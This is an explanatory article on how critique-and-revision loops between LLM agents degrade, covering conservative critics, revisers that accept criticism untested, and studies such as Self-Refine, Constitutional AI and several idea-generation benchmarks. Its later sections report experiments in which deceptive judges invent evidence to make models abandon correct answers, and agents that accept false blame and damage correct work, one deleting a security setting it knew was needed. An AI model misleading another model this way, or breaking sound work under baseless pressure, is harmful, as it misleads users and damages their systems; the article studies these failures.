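# How Critique and Revision Loops Between AI Agents Degrade: Conservative Critics, Compliant Revisers and Compounding Drift

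## How a critique and revision loop works

In a critique and revision loop, large language models (LLMs) take a piece of work through several drafts. A *generator* writes the first draft, a *critic* comments on it, and a *reviser* rewrites it in response to the comments. One critique followed by one revision makes a *round*, and the rounds continue until a stopping rule ends them. Often a single model plays all three roles under different prompts, which is usually called *self-refinement*.

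Developers use critique and revision loops for code, dialogue, plans and, more recently, research ideas. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists the loop, as "Generator-Critic", among 28 patterns for building AI agents, which are systems in which an LLM works through a task in several steps. A second look can catch what the first draft missed, but it can also be biased, and the bias can add up as the loop repeats. If the critic favours caution and the reviser does whatever the critic asks, a bold draft may become safe and middling, even though each change looked sensible.

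### The parts of the loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as a short algorithm. Let x be the task, M the model, and y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on the successive drafts. Each step is one call to the model with its own prompt p:

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen, x)
- Critique: f_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)
- Revision: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, f₀, …, y_t, f_t)

The critic's prompt contains only the task and the latest draft, so the critic cannot detect that the third draft lacks something good that the first one had. The reviser's prompt contains every earlier draft and critique, but its instruction is to improve the newest draft according to the newest comments. The loop normally returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better. Madaan and colleagues made an exception for a task of inventing acronyms, where a revision could improve one quality and spoil another.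 For that task, they also had the model score each draft and used the scores to guide the choice of output.

A loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the critic reports that nothing needs fixing, or when a score reaches a threshold. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. A threshold can mean that the loop rarely runs, which limits how much it can improve or degrade the work. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026), a study of LLM-written research ideas on 30 problems, used a loop that revised an idea only if it scored below 4 out of 5 for novelty. In one condition 28 of the 30 ideas passed on the first attempt, and in the other 26 did. The paper attributes this to the scoring, which gave most first drafts a 4.

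What the critic must return matters as much as when it stops. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to find flaws in summaries and forced the critic to name one "even if the answer is perfect". As safeguards, the model also estimated whether the answer contained a flaw and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. The *Self-Refine* algorithm passes the critique straight to the reviser without checking whether it is valid and helpful.

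The comments may also come from a source other than the model that wrote the draft. Huang and Zhou distinguish self-critique, critique by a different model, and critique based on a tool such as a test suite or a calculator. The tool provides an *external check*, meaning information from outside the models' own text. They write that deployed systems settle after one or two passes, and that a loop without a stopping criterion may over-edit or oscillate.

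### Denario's idea_maker and idea_hater

Denario, a research assistant made up of many LLM agents, uses a critique and revision loop between two of them to produce research ideas. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system proposes a study, searches the literature, runs code and drafts a paper. To produce the idea, the idea_maker reads a description of a dataset and proposes a project, which the idea_hater reviews for feasibility, scientific value and relevance to the data. The idea_maker then uses the description, the current idea and the critique to improve the idea or replace it. In the fast mode, the first draft goes through three rounds of critique and revision, which takes seven model calls in total and about 15 seconds.

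Denario also has a slower mode that takes roughly four minutes and costs roughly one dollar per idea. The idea_maker proposes five ideas, the idea_hater criticises all five, the idea_maker picks and improves two, and after another critique the idea_maker picks one. The fast mode, by contrast, follows a single idea, so anything a revision deletes is lost unless the idea_maker happens to generate it again. In the slow mode, an unusual idea can lose to a conventional one in a single selection, but it goes through fewer rounds of rewriting.

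The idea_hater's instructions alone don't establish whether its comments favor cautious ideas. Its name suggests that they do, and the designers want it to keep ideas "realistic, impactful, and tightly connected to the available data", criteria that mostly favor caution. But in a sample plan for a database of perovskite solar cells, the system's instructions also told the idea_hater to weigh originality and novelty.

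Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues justify the loop by analogy with human teams, who brainstorm and then refine, and by earlier work in which a large team of agents produced better ideas than one agent. They discuss extra rounds only for a different pair of agents, a planner and a plan reviewer that divide a task into steps. With more than one round of review, the plans often became "overly complex and ineffective", so the team generally sets the number to one. Here repeated review made the plans more complicated rather than more cautious. ICCUB, the University of Barcelona's institute of cosmos sciences, whose researchers contributed to Denario, reports that only a fraction of the system's outputs yield novel insights. That assessment covers the entire system, so it doesn't show whether the idea loop helped or hurt.

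### Early results, for and against

The modern history of these loops starts with two papers from 2023 that seem to contradict each other. Saunders and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that large models, but not small ones, could use their own critiques to improve summaries. With the best critiques from several samples, the summaries improved more than when the models were simply asked for a better answer.

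Madaan and colleagues tried self-refinement with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft. The gains varied widely. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. The average also combines different measures, since some tasks were scored automatically and others by human or GPT-4 judges who chose between two texts. Where the paper gives scores for each round, they keep rising, but by less each time. On a task of writing sentences that include 20 to 30 given words, the average score went from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7.

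The loop failed on maths because the critic could not tell right answers from wrong ones. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's comment on a maths answer was that everything looked good. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failures by hand, from maths and code optimisation. In 61% the critique had suggested an unsuitable fix, in 33% it had put the error in the wrong place, and in only 6% had the reviser mishandled good advice. In a third of the 35 successes, the reviser fixed the work even though the critique was partly wrong.

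Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why some earlier work had found large gains on reasoning. The loop in that work had access to the correct answers and stopped as soon as the model was right, so it could fix wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones. With this answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, and accuracy fell. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the key; GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

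| Model and test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The losses come from *false reversals*, in which a mistaken critique leads the loop to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it was more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The decline is uneven. Both GPT models recovered a little on CommonSenseQA in the second round, while GPT-4 and Llama-2 kept falling on GSM8K.

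Huang and colleagues also objected that one of the gains in *Self-Refine* came at least partly from giving the model an instruction late. In the sentence-writing task, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all the words, but the critique step checked for missing ones. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and self-refinement then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

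The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Self-refinement helped where the model could recognise a better text but failed where it could not recognise a correct answer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that loops might work for style or safety. The models they tested have since been superseded, so the percentages are out of date. The dispute continued as *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) took the opposite side to Huang and colleagues, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) set out to address what it terms a "blind spot". Designers still work from the findings of the two 2023 papers, both of which Huang and Zhou cite as guidance.

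### Three baselines for degradation

Whether a loop has degraded depends on what you compare it with. Let q(y) be the quality of a draft y, and suppose the loop runs for T rounds.

- **The first draft.** The loop has degraded if q(y_T) is lower than q(y₀). The rounds did net harm, and the user should have stopped before they began.
- **The best draft so far.** The loop has degraded if q(y_T) is lower than the highest of q(y₀), …, q(y_T). It found something better than what it returned.
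- **Equal computing.** A loop of T rounds makes 1 + 2T model calls. It has degraded, in this sense, if the same computing would have bought a better result from independent drafts and a way to choose among them. For Denario's fast mode the rival is seven separate ideas. (Equal calls only approximate equal computing, because a reviser that rereads the whole history has longer prompts.)

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much the verdict on a loop can depend on what it is compared with. They tested debate, a related method, by having three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time, while the debate reached 83.2% after one round and 83.0% after two. The two-round debate was clearly better than a single answer, and the 0.2-point drop after the first round is too small to mean much. But the two-round debate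 used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

A majority vote requires answers that can be counted, so it can't choose among research proposals. For open-ended work like this, the equal-computing baseline needs a judge, whose faults can affect the result. In a similar comparison by Madaan and colleagues, human raters preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four independent drafts. This is evidence for the loop, but it ran for up to four rounds, which can take nine calls, so the independent drafts may have used less computing.

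For a maths problem, q is whether the answer is right. A research proposal has several qualities, and a revision may raise its feasibility but lower its *originality*, the distance between the idea and existing work. We therefore need to specify which quality fell when we say that a loop degrades such work.

### The argument for drift

The case that these loops slide toward safe output has three premises:

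1. The critic's errors lean toward caution.
2. The reviser adopts the advice without testing it.
3. Each round starts from the last round's output, and nothing restores what an earlier round removed.

According to this argument, the work therefore drifts toward safe, typical proposals. *Drift* here means movement in one direction that adds up over rounds, as opposed to random variation. The conclusion depends on all three premises. If the critic's mistakes had no consistent direction, revisions would change the work without pushing it any one way. A reviser that checked each comment could reject the bad ones. And if the loop could return to an earlier draft, a loss in one round would not have to last.

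None of the premises is built into every loop. *SciMON* (2023), another system for generating research ideas, retrieves existing papers, measures how similar the new idea is to them, and tells the model to make the idea more different. *Deep Ideation* (2025) trains its critic to match the standards of peer reviewers, so any bias in its feedback should depend on the bias in those standards. *Self-Refine* reports some successful revisions that began from partly wrong critiques, which is evidence against the premise that revisers accept everything they are told. The total effect of a small bias over many rounds has to be calculated.

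Suppose a generator has ten years of underwater recordings from a harbour and proposes to estimate the oxygen in the water from the crackle of snapping shrimp. Because dredging lowers the oxygen without changing the temperature, it proposes to include the weeks after dredging, which other analysts discard. It also proposes to publish a forecast of the next low-oxygen event.

In round one, the critic warns that dredging contaminates the recordings, so the reviser drops the weeks with dredging. In round two, the critic points out that a public forecast may fail, so the reviser replaces it with a correlation over past data. In round three, the critic objects that the shrimp may be responding to temperature instead of oxygen. The reviser stops studying the shrimp and proposes to compare a standard index of underwater sound with water temperature over ten years.

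Every comment was reasonable, and the final proposal is easier to carry out than the first, but almost anyone with the recordings might have suggested it. The weeks after dredging were the ones that could separate the effects of oxygen and temperature, so they would have answered the third objection well, but the reviser had deleted them two rounds earlier.

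## Conservative critics

The harbour proposal became ordinary because the reviser answered each objection by deleting something. It could instead have proposed filtering out the dredgers' noise, or keeping the forecast private until it had proved reliable. A critic can be biased toward caution in both the faults it looks for and the repairs it suggests.

### What makes a critic conservative

A *conservative critic* is one whose advice systematically moves work toward familiar, low-risk content. To test a critic for this, we need to know where its advice leads and where good advice would have led. Let o(y) be the originality of a draft y. Let y_c be the draft we get by following the critic's advice exactly, and y_e the draft we get by following a well-informed expert instead. The critic is conservative if two things hold on average over many drafts:

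- o(y_c) < o(y): the advice lowers originality.
- o(y_c) < o(y_e): the result is less original than the expert's advice would have made it.

Comparing a critic with the expert avoids calling it conservative when it rightly rejects an impossible experiment. Suppose the harbour proposal had also promised to compare the shrimp's crackle with oxygen readings from years in which nobody measured oxygen. A critic that deletes this comparison makes the proposal less original, but the expert would delete it too, so the critic doesn't count as conservative. If the expert would instead have estimated the missing readings from sediment, a critic that simply deletes the comparison is right about the fault but still conservative in how it fixes it.

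Conservatism is easy to confuse with other habits. The table shows how each habit would affect two sound drafts, one bold and one dull.

| Type of critic | Response to the bold draft | Response to the dull draft |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Asks for something safer | Asks for little |
| Harsh | Finds many faults, gives a low score | Finds many faults, gives a low score |
| Inaccurate | Makes mistakes in no steady direction | Makes mistakes in no steady direction |
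| Reluctant to ask for changes | Approves it | Approves it |

One critic can have several of these habits. It might give generous scores but cautious suggestions, so a reader who checks only the scores would miss the problem.

The user may also prefer caution. A student with three months and no budget needs a project that will work, so a critic is right to steer the student toward one. The expert in the test therefore has to judge by the user's aims.

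Most of the evidence covers only part of this test, such as how critics score novelty or how originality changes after revision. It bears on four possible causes: risks may be easier to name than missed opportunities, models may be biased toward familiar text, the criterion may reward only one side, or the system may require a repair the draft doesn't need.

### Risks and missed opportunities

Critics can spot risks more easily than missed opportunities because risks are usually visible in the draft. If a proposal compares underwater sound with water temperature, a critic can easily object that both vary with the season. To object that the proposal ignores shrimp as a source of the sound, the critic would have to think of shrimp itself. A critic that reads only the newest draft, as in *Self-Refine*, can't find the idea in an earlier version either.

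Research on AI peer review gives this explanation some indirect support. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues, who found that LLM reviews focus too much on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites another evaluation that found LLM reviewers inconsistent and weaker at assessing novelty and checking facts.

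Neither finding shows that AI reviewers penalize novelty, as opposed to giving it no weight. In a loop, though, ignoring novelty may be enough to cause drift. If a revision gives up some novelty for some validity, a critic that considers only validity will see an improvement, and its next critique won't ask for the lost novelty to be restored. To test directly whether AI reviewers penalize novelty, researchers could have them score pairs of papers that are equally sound but differ in novelty.

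Human reviewers may have a similar gap. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on papers with those of human reviewers. The overlap averaged 30.9% for Nature journals and 39.2% for ICLR, a machine learning conference, about as much as human reviewers overlap with one another. But overlap counts only the points that reviewers made, so it doesn't measure what GPT-4 and the human reviewers both left out.

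Novelty is also harder to judge than feasibility. Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, built a system for generating research ideas and asked 15 experts to rate its output. The experts' agreement was 0.70 on feasibility but only 0.41 on novelty, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues also trained models to score ideas, and the models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83 for feasibility and 0.74 for novelty. A critic is therefore more reliable when judging whether an idea will work than whether it is new. This could push critics toward comments on feasibility, or it could just make their comments on novelty noisier.

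### Familiar text

Some of the evidence on how AI critics treat well-known ideas suggests that they do not favour the likely over the unusual, although they might be expected to because language models learn by predicting likely text.

*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model proposes a one-paragraph research hypothesis. Three LLM critics score it from 1 to 10 on originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity, with originality weighted most heavily. Mo and colleagues tested an early version of the critic on highly cited landmark papers that they had rewritten as hypotheses. These averaged 4.78, below the 5.20 average for ideas written by models.

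Mo and colleagues attribute the result to what the critic learned in training. It recognised the landmark ideas as already known, so it gave them about 5 for originality. A model's fluent recombinations of existing ideas matched no precedent from the critic's training, so it gave them about 8. Because this critic penalised familiar ideas, it would probably push work in a loop toward combinations that only look new. These might be middling, but they wouldn't be the safe choices that the argument for drift predicts.

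For the final version, Mo and colleagues had the critics justify each originality score by comparison with earlier papers found in a search, and changed the scoring rules for the other qualities. Seven hypotheses based on recent award-winning papers then averaged 7.71, higher than any model's average.

The new critic worked much better in some fields than in others. Landmark papers scored 2.14 points higher on originality than the strongest model's ideas in computer science, but only 0.28 points higher in biology. Biology has a dense literature, so the search tended to find papers in the same line of work, which made a real advance look like a small step. AI critics do seem to undervalue novel work in such fields, but the cause is how they use search results, not a preference for familiar prose.

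### One-sided criteria

A criterion that rewards only safety favours the safest draft, whatever else that draft lacks. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) used such a criterion in an early critique and revision loop, which aimed to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful replies. A model that already gave helpful answers received prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. It criticised its own reply, then rewrote it to remove the harm. It did this four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, all about harmlessness.

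Separate models trained on human preferences scored the replies. Harmlessness rose with each revision, while helpfulness fell. A score combining the two also rose, so by that measure the loop improved the replies.

Some of the lost helpfulness was desirable. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a good reply should score low on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also warn that high scores from such models are less reliable. When they read the replies, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later revisions made less obvious improvements. The revised replies were rarely evasive, so the model had not simply learned to refuse.

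The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a less harmful reply, large models did about as well. The direction of change therefore came mostly from the harmlessness criterion, which the revision instruction also contained. More accurate critiques might have produced similar revisions.

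Li and colleagues found a comparable pattern in research ideas. Their system has separate controls for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and GPT-4 scored the ideas with the help of a literature search. With only the feasibility control on, feasibility rose from 5.7 to 6.8 and novelty fell from 5.4 to 5.1. With only the novelty control on, novelty rose to 6.3 and feasibility fell to 5.3. With all three controls on, and their strength adjusted sentence by sentence, novelty reached 6.2 and feasibility 6.4. The controls act on the generator, so the experiment tests one-sided criteria rather than critics, but it suggests that a criterion covering both novelty and feasibility could prevent much of the loss.

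### Compulsory repairs

Just as Saunders and colleagues forced their critic to name a flaw, a system can force its critic to propose a repair, and a repair to a draft that doesn't need one may cost something. Mo and colleagues tested this in a refinement loop that they added to their benchmark. The model searches the literature, writes a draft and submits it for feedback at least once before finishing. In their most elaborate design, the feedback comes about as follows:

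1. A planner assigns two to four expert roles to suit the draft, at least one for novelty and one for feasibility. Each expert reviews the draft separately.
2. A novelty critic uses the reviews to state the draft's "novel core" in one sentence, and rates its originality against the literature.
3. A feasibility critic receives the core with the instruction "DO NOT WEAKEN". It rates the draft's other qualities and writes a repair.
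4. A fixed rule chooses the next step. If the proposed mechanism is inconsistent or a fact is missing, the model searches again. If any weakness rates at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, the model revises. Otherwise it can accept the draft.

This design assigns novelty and feasibility to different critics and explicitly protects the original part of the idea. Mo and colleagues tested it on two Qwen models and two stronger DeepSeek-V4 models. On Qwen, the loop raised originality by 0.47 and feasibility by 0.67, so a feasibility critic doesn't always make ideas less original. On DeepSeek, originality fell by 0.22, and the total score changed by only +0.14 on the Flash model and -0.06 on the Pro model. Across all four models, the total rose by about 0.25, but the gain was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several designs.

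Mo and colleagues suspected that the compulsory repair had caused the loss on DeepSeek. The feasibility critic had to write a repair even when the draft was already feasible, and the resulting edit could make the draft less original for no benefit. They added a gate that withheld the repair whenever the feasibility weakness was rated below 2.

In a small pilot, with 31 cases for one model and 17 for the other, the gated version looked better. But in the full run, with 45 cases per model, it scored lower than the ungated version, by 0.04 on Flash and 0.16 on Pro. On Pro, originality still fell, by 0.42. Mo and colleagues present this as a warning against drawing conclusions from small pilots.

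The differences are too small to show that the gate did harm, but they don't support the idea that compulsory repairs caused the loss. The gate was also an imperfect test. It relied on the feasibility critic's own rating, so a critic that exaggerated weaknesses would still have issued repairs. A poor rating on another quality, such as clarity or impact, could also trigger a revision. Mo and colleagues think that the DeepSeek models had little originality left to gain. That would explain why the loop didn't raise originality, but not why originality fell.

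It is also unclear whether the separate critics helped. In another version, a single model summarised the same expert reviews in free text, and the total score differed by only 0.03. Every version included the protected core, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the instruction not to weaken it.

The loop also did worse than the equal-computing baseline. It used about 21 model calls per idea, while one ordinary attempt used about seven, so Mo and colleagues compared it with the highest-scoring of three ordinary attempts. A single attempt averaged 5.31, the loop 5.55 and the best of three 6.10. The best of three beat the loop on three of the four models and tied with it on the smallest. However, the same critics picked the best attempt and supplied the reported score. The 6.10 is therefore an upper bound on what the extra computing could achieve, since a real user would need some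 other way to choose.

All these results depend on LLM critics. In a preliminary check on 100 pairs of computer science ideas, the critics agreed with the majority of human judges on 77% of pairs, and on 96% of the 27 pairs where the difference was large. Mo and colleagues say their human checks give the weakest support for originality, so a change of 0.2 points in originality is weak evidence that people would find the ideas less original.

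### Lenient critics

Many AI critics instead approve too much. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which presents a system for checking the novelty of papers, cites evaluations in which LLM judges inflated ratings, distorted acceptance decisions and missed subtle flaws in method. The same happened in critique and revision loops, where ChatGPT approved almost every maths answer in *Self-Refine* and the scorer in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* passed nearly every first draft.

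A critic may be especially lenient toward its own model's work. Mo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. However, the rankings in Mo and colleagues' own benchmark barely changed when they removed every case in which a critic had scored a model from its own family. That may be because they had already limited the effect of favouritism by using three critics for each quality and discarding the highest score. A self-refinement loop has only one critic and usually lacks this protection.

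Leniency weakens the argument for drift only if the critic's approval ends the loop, because a bold draft then stays bold. In Denario's fast mode, the critic comments for three rounds regardless of how good the idea is. It could approve the idea and still attach a few cautious suggestions each round, and the effect would then depend on how those suggestions add up.

Leniency can also hide a failure. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their loop may have praised drafts when it should have tested them, and they suggest feeding it deliberately weak drafts to check.

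### When caution is right

A critic is sometimes right to be cautious about a bold idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) examined what happened when people carried out ideas that had seemed good before they were tried. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language processing. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but could not change the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results.

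Expert reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those the same ideas had received in an earlier study, before anyone had tried them. The table gives the averages out of 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
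| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas' final averages were also lower, but that difference was not significant when each idea counted once.

A critic that marked down the AI ideas would have been right on average. Even their novelty scores fell by about a point, which suggests that some of the originality a cautious critic might have removed was only apparent. The model that generated the ideas is several generations old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems.

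The study does not show that cautious revisions would have helped, because nobody carried out a safer version of the same ideas. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. If expert reviewers could not tell which ideas would still score well after execution, an AI critic may struggle too. That is a reason to be sceptical of all untested ideas, but it gives a critic little guidance on which part of a particular idea to cut.

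Experts also tend to prefer feasible ideas. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a platform where PhD students and faculty members compare pairs of AI outputs without knowing which system produced them. These voters favoured ideas that were both new and practical. *OmniScientist* warns that too much weight on feasibility may produce "conservative, incremental ideas", though it supports this with examples rather than figures.

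Novelty often trades off against feasibility. When Li and colleagues increased the strength of their novelty control from 1 to 4, novelty rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9. Their experts also remarked that the control made ideas more creative but sometimes less practical.

Existing research systems also differ in whether they favor feasibility or originality. In *GROUND, ITERATE, TRACE*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare several of them. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the idea-writing stage of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, scored 7.90 for feasibility and 4.69 for originality. An agent whose prompts encouraged boldness scored 4.37 for feasibility and 7.16 for originality. With GLM-5.2, the contrast was weaker, and The AI Scientist scored higher than a single plain prompt on both.

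A poor idea can improve in both novelty and feasibility, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. In the expert ratings that Li and colleagues collected, using all three controls together raised novelty from 5.2 to 5.7 and feasibility from 5.7 to 6.4. When Mo and colleagues asked models to write down a field's known mechanisms and open problems before proposing an idea, feasibility rose by 0.32 and originality stayed about the same.

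## Revisers that accept criticism without testing it

A conservative critic makes the work more cautious only if the reviser acts on its advice, and the argument for drift assumes that the reviser does so without testing that advice. Several recent experiments examine this assumption by giving models criticism that the experimenters know to be right or wrong. Most use code, exam questions or configuration files, where the experimenters can establish that a critique is mistaken, so the results apply less directly to research proposals.

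### Acceptance, deference and agreement

*Uncritical acceptance* means adopting criticism without checking whether it is right. The fault is in how the reviser decides, so it can go unnoticed as long as the critic gives good advice.

A reviser can sometimes reasonably follow a critic whose point it can't verify. Suppose the critic of the harbour proposal had read the port's maintenance log and reported that the dredging crew switched off the underwater microphones. The reviser can't see the log, but it has good reason to drop the affected weeks. This deference is justified because the critic plausibly knows something the reviser doesn't, and the reviser has no evidence against it. A reviser that accepts criticism uncritically would have dropped the weeks even if the critic had mentioned no log.

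A reviser can also agree with criticism in words but change nothing. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, call this verbal capitulation. They falsely accused AI agents of mistakes, and the model Grok-4.5 responded this way in 6.4% of runs. Anyone who read only the replies would have counted these runs as failures, although the work was intact. Other agents never accepted the blame but damaged the work anyway. Researchers therefore have to compare the work before and after the criticism to measure uncritical acceptance.

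### False reversals and missed corrections

Besides causing false reversals, a reviser can leave a real defect in place after a valid critique, which is a *missed correction*. If it fixes the defect, that is a *successful correction*. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, combines the two errors in one score:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − false reversal rate) + successful correction rate) / 2

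The false reversal rate is the share of mistaken critiques that lead the reviser to break sound work. The successful correction rate is the share of valid critiques that lead the reviser to fix the defect. The table applies the formula to four imaginary revisers, each of which receives 100 mistaken critiques and 100 valid ones.

| Reviser | Sound work broken | Defects fixed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
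| Ignores all criticism | 0 | 0 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Obeys all criticism | 100 | 100 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Obeys half, at random | 50 | 50 | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Usually tells good criticism from bad | 20 | 80 | (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8 |

The score depends only on the difference between the two rates, so a reviser can't raise it just by becoming more or less willing to change. One of Bui's variants kept every claim to which the agent had given a confidence of at least 0.75, whatever the critic said. It behaved much like the reviser that ignores everything, with a balanced accuracy between 0.496 and 0.500 on all four models tested.

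Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, but a user may not. Bui also gives a formula for the expected cost. Let q be the share of critiques that are mistaken, c_break the cost of breaking sound work and c_miss the cost of leaving a defect:

expected cost = q · c_break · (false reversal rate) + (1 − q) · c_miss · (1 − successful correction rate)

If q is the probability that a criticism is wrong, a reviser that accepts every criticism has an expected loss of q · c_break, where c_break is the harm from changing something that was correct. A reviser that ignores every criticism has an expected loss of (1 − q) · c_miss, where c_miss is the harm from leaving an error in place. If c_break and c_miss are equal, accepting everything is better than ignoring everything whenever the critic is right more than half the time. Accepting criticism without testing it is most harmful when the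 critic is often wrong, or when the loop can't recover what it deletes, which makes c_break larger.

### How easily models abandon correct work

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke et al., 2025) tested how models respond to misleading critics. A hypercritical judge called every answer wrong, while a malicious judge attacked only the correct ones. Some judges used stock phrases of discouragement, some invented studies and statistics, and some searched the web for real passages that supported a wrong answer. In most tests, the same model answered the question and judged the answer. The answering model had instructions to assess the feedback critically and to revise only when the feedback warranted it.

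GPT-4o readily abandoned correct answers when criticized. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after a single baseless complaint from a hypercritical judge, and to 54.6% when the judge invented scholarly evidence. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, fell only from about 98% to 93% after a baseless complaint.

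GPT-4o did have some ability to tell which answers to change. After the same baseless complaint, it corrected 63% of its wrong answers, and the figures imply that it falsely reversed roughly 24% of its correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.70. But a reviser has to be more selective when more of its first answers are correct, and only 3.5% of GPT-4o's were wrong, so nearly all the complaints were mistaken. The feedback lowered its accuracy by 20 points, with corrections adding about 2 points and false reversals removing about 23.

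The judges that cited real web pages reduced accuracy the most, by more than half for most of the strongest models. Some of the changed answers may have been justified, because Ming and colleagues used only questions for which three separate searches each found plausible evidence for another answer. One question asked which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the official answer was plastic bottles. The judge pointed out that aluminium smelters use a form of coke made from crude oil, so aluminium cans might also qualify. But accuracy also fell sharply on a second set of questions, each accompanied by a passage that settled the answer.

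Ming and colleagues also repeated the hypercritical feedback for four rounds. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, while o4-mini stayed fairly stable. A compliant reviser may therefore oscillate rather than drift if the critic says only that the current answer is wrong.

### False accusations against finished work

The models that Ming and colleagues tested are now old, but Mao and colleagues found the same weakness in much newer ones. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, contains 365 tasks in which an agent works with files and services. In some tasks the agent inherits finished work with a record of why it is right, and in others it first does the work itself. It then encounters a false claim, in a message, a file or some other part of the workspace, that this work caused a later problem. A run is scored only if the work was correct before the claim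 appeared.

The agent can't reach the systems that hold the facts needed to settle the matter. It has evidence that supports the existing work, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts. Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying a fixed set of events on the final state. For a task about a website's security certificate, the replay attempts 60 encrypted connections and counts the failures.

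The table gives results for seven of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The second column gives the number of runs in which the agent accepted at least part of the blame.

| Model | Accepted blame (% of runs) | Damaged correct work (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 8.7 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.0 | 23.4 |
| Grok-4.5 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
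| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7 | 60.0 |

The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. When Claude-Opus-5 made a damaging change, it had usually first cited the evidence supporting the existing work. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the current setting would disable encrypted connections, and then deleted the setting. An agent can therefore check a criticism, find good reason to doubt it and still comply, which has the same effect on the work as accepting the criticism unchecked.

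The reviser in a critique and revision loop usually works on something it has just written, so the tasks in which agents did the work themselves are the closer comparison. In these tasks, agents used the supporting evidence somewhat less than in tasks with inherited work, and they resisted the accusation on the basis of evidence about 7 percentage points less often. The average harm was about a point lower, though, so the overall difference was small.

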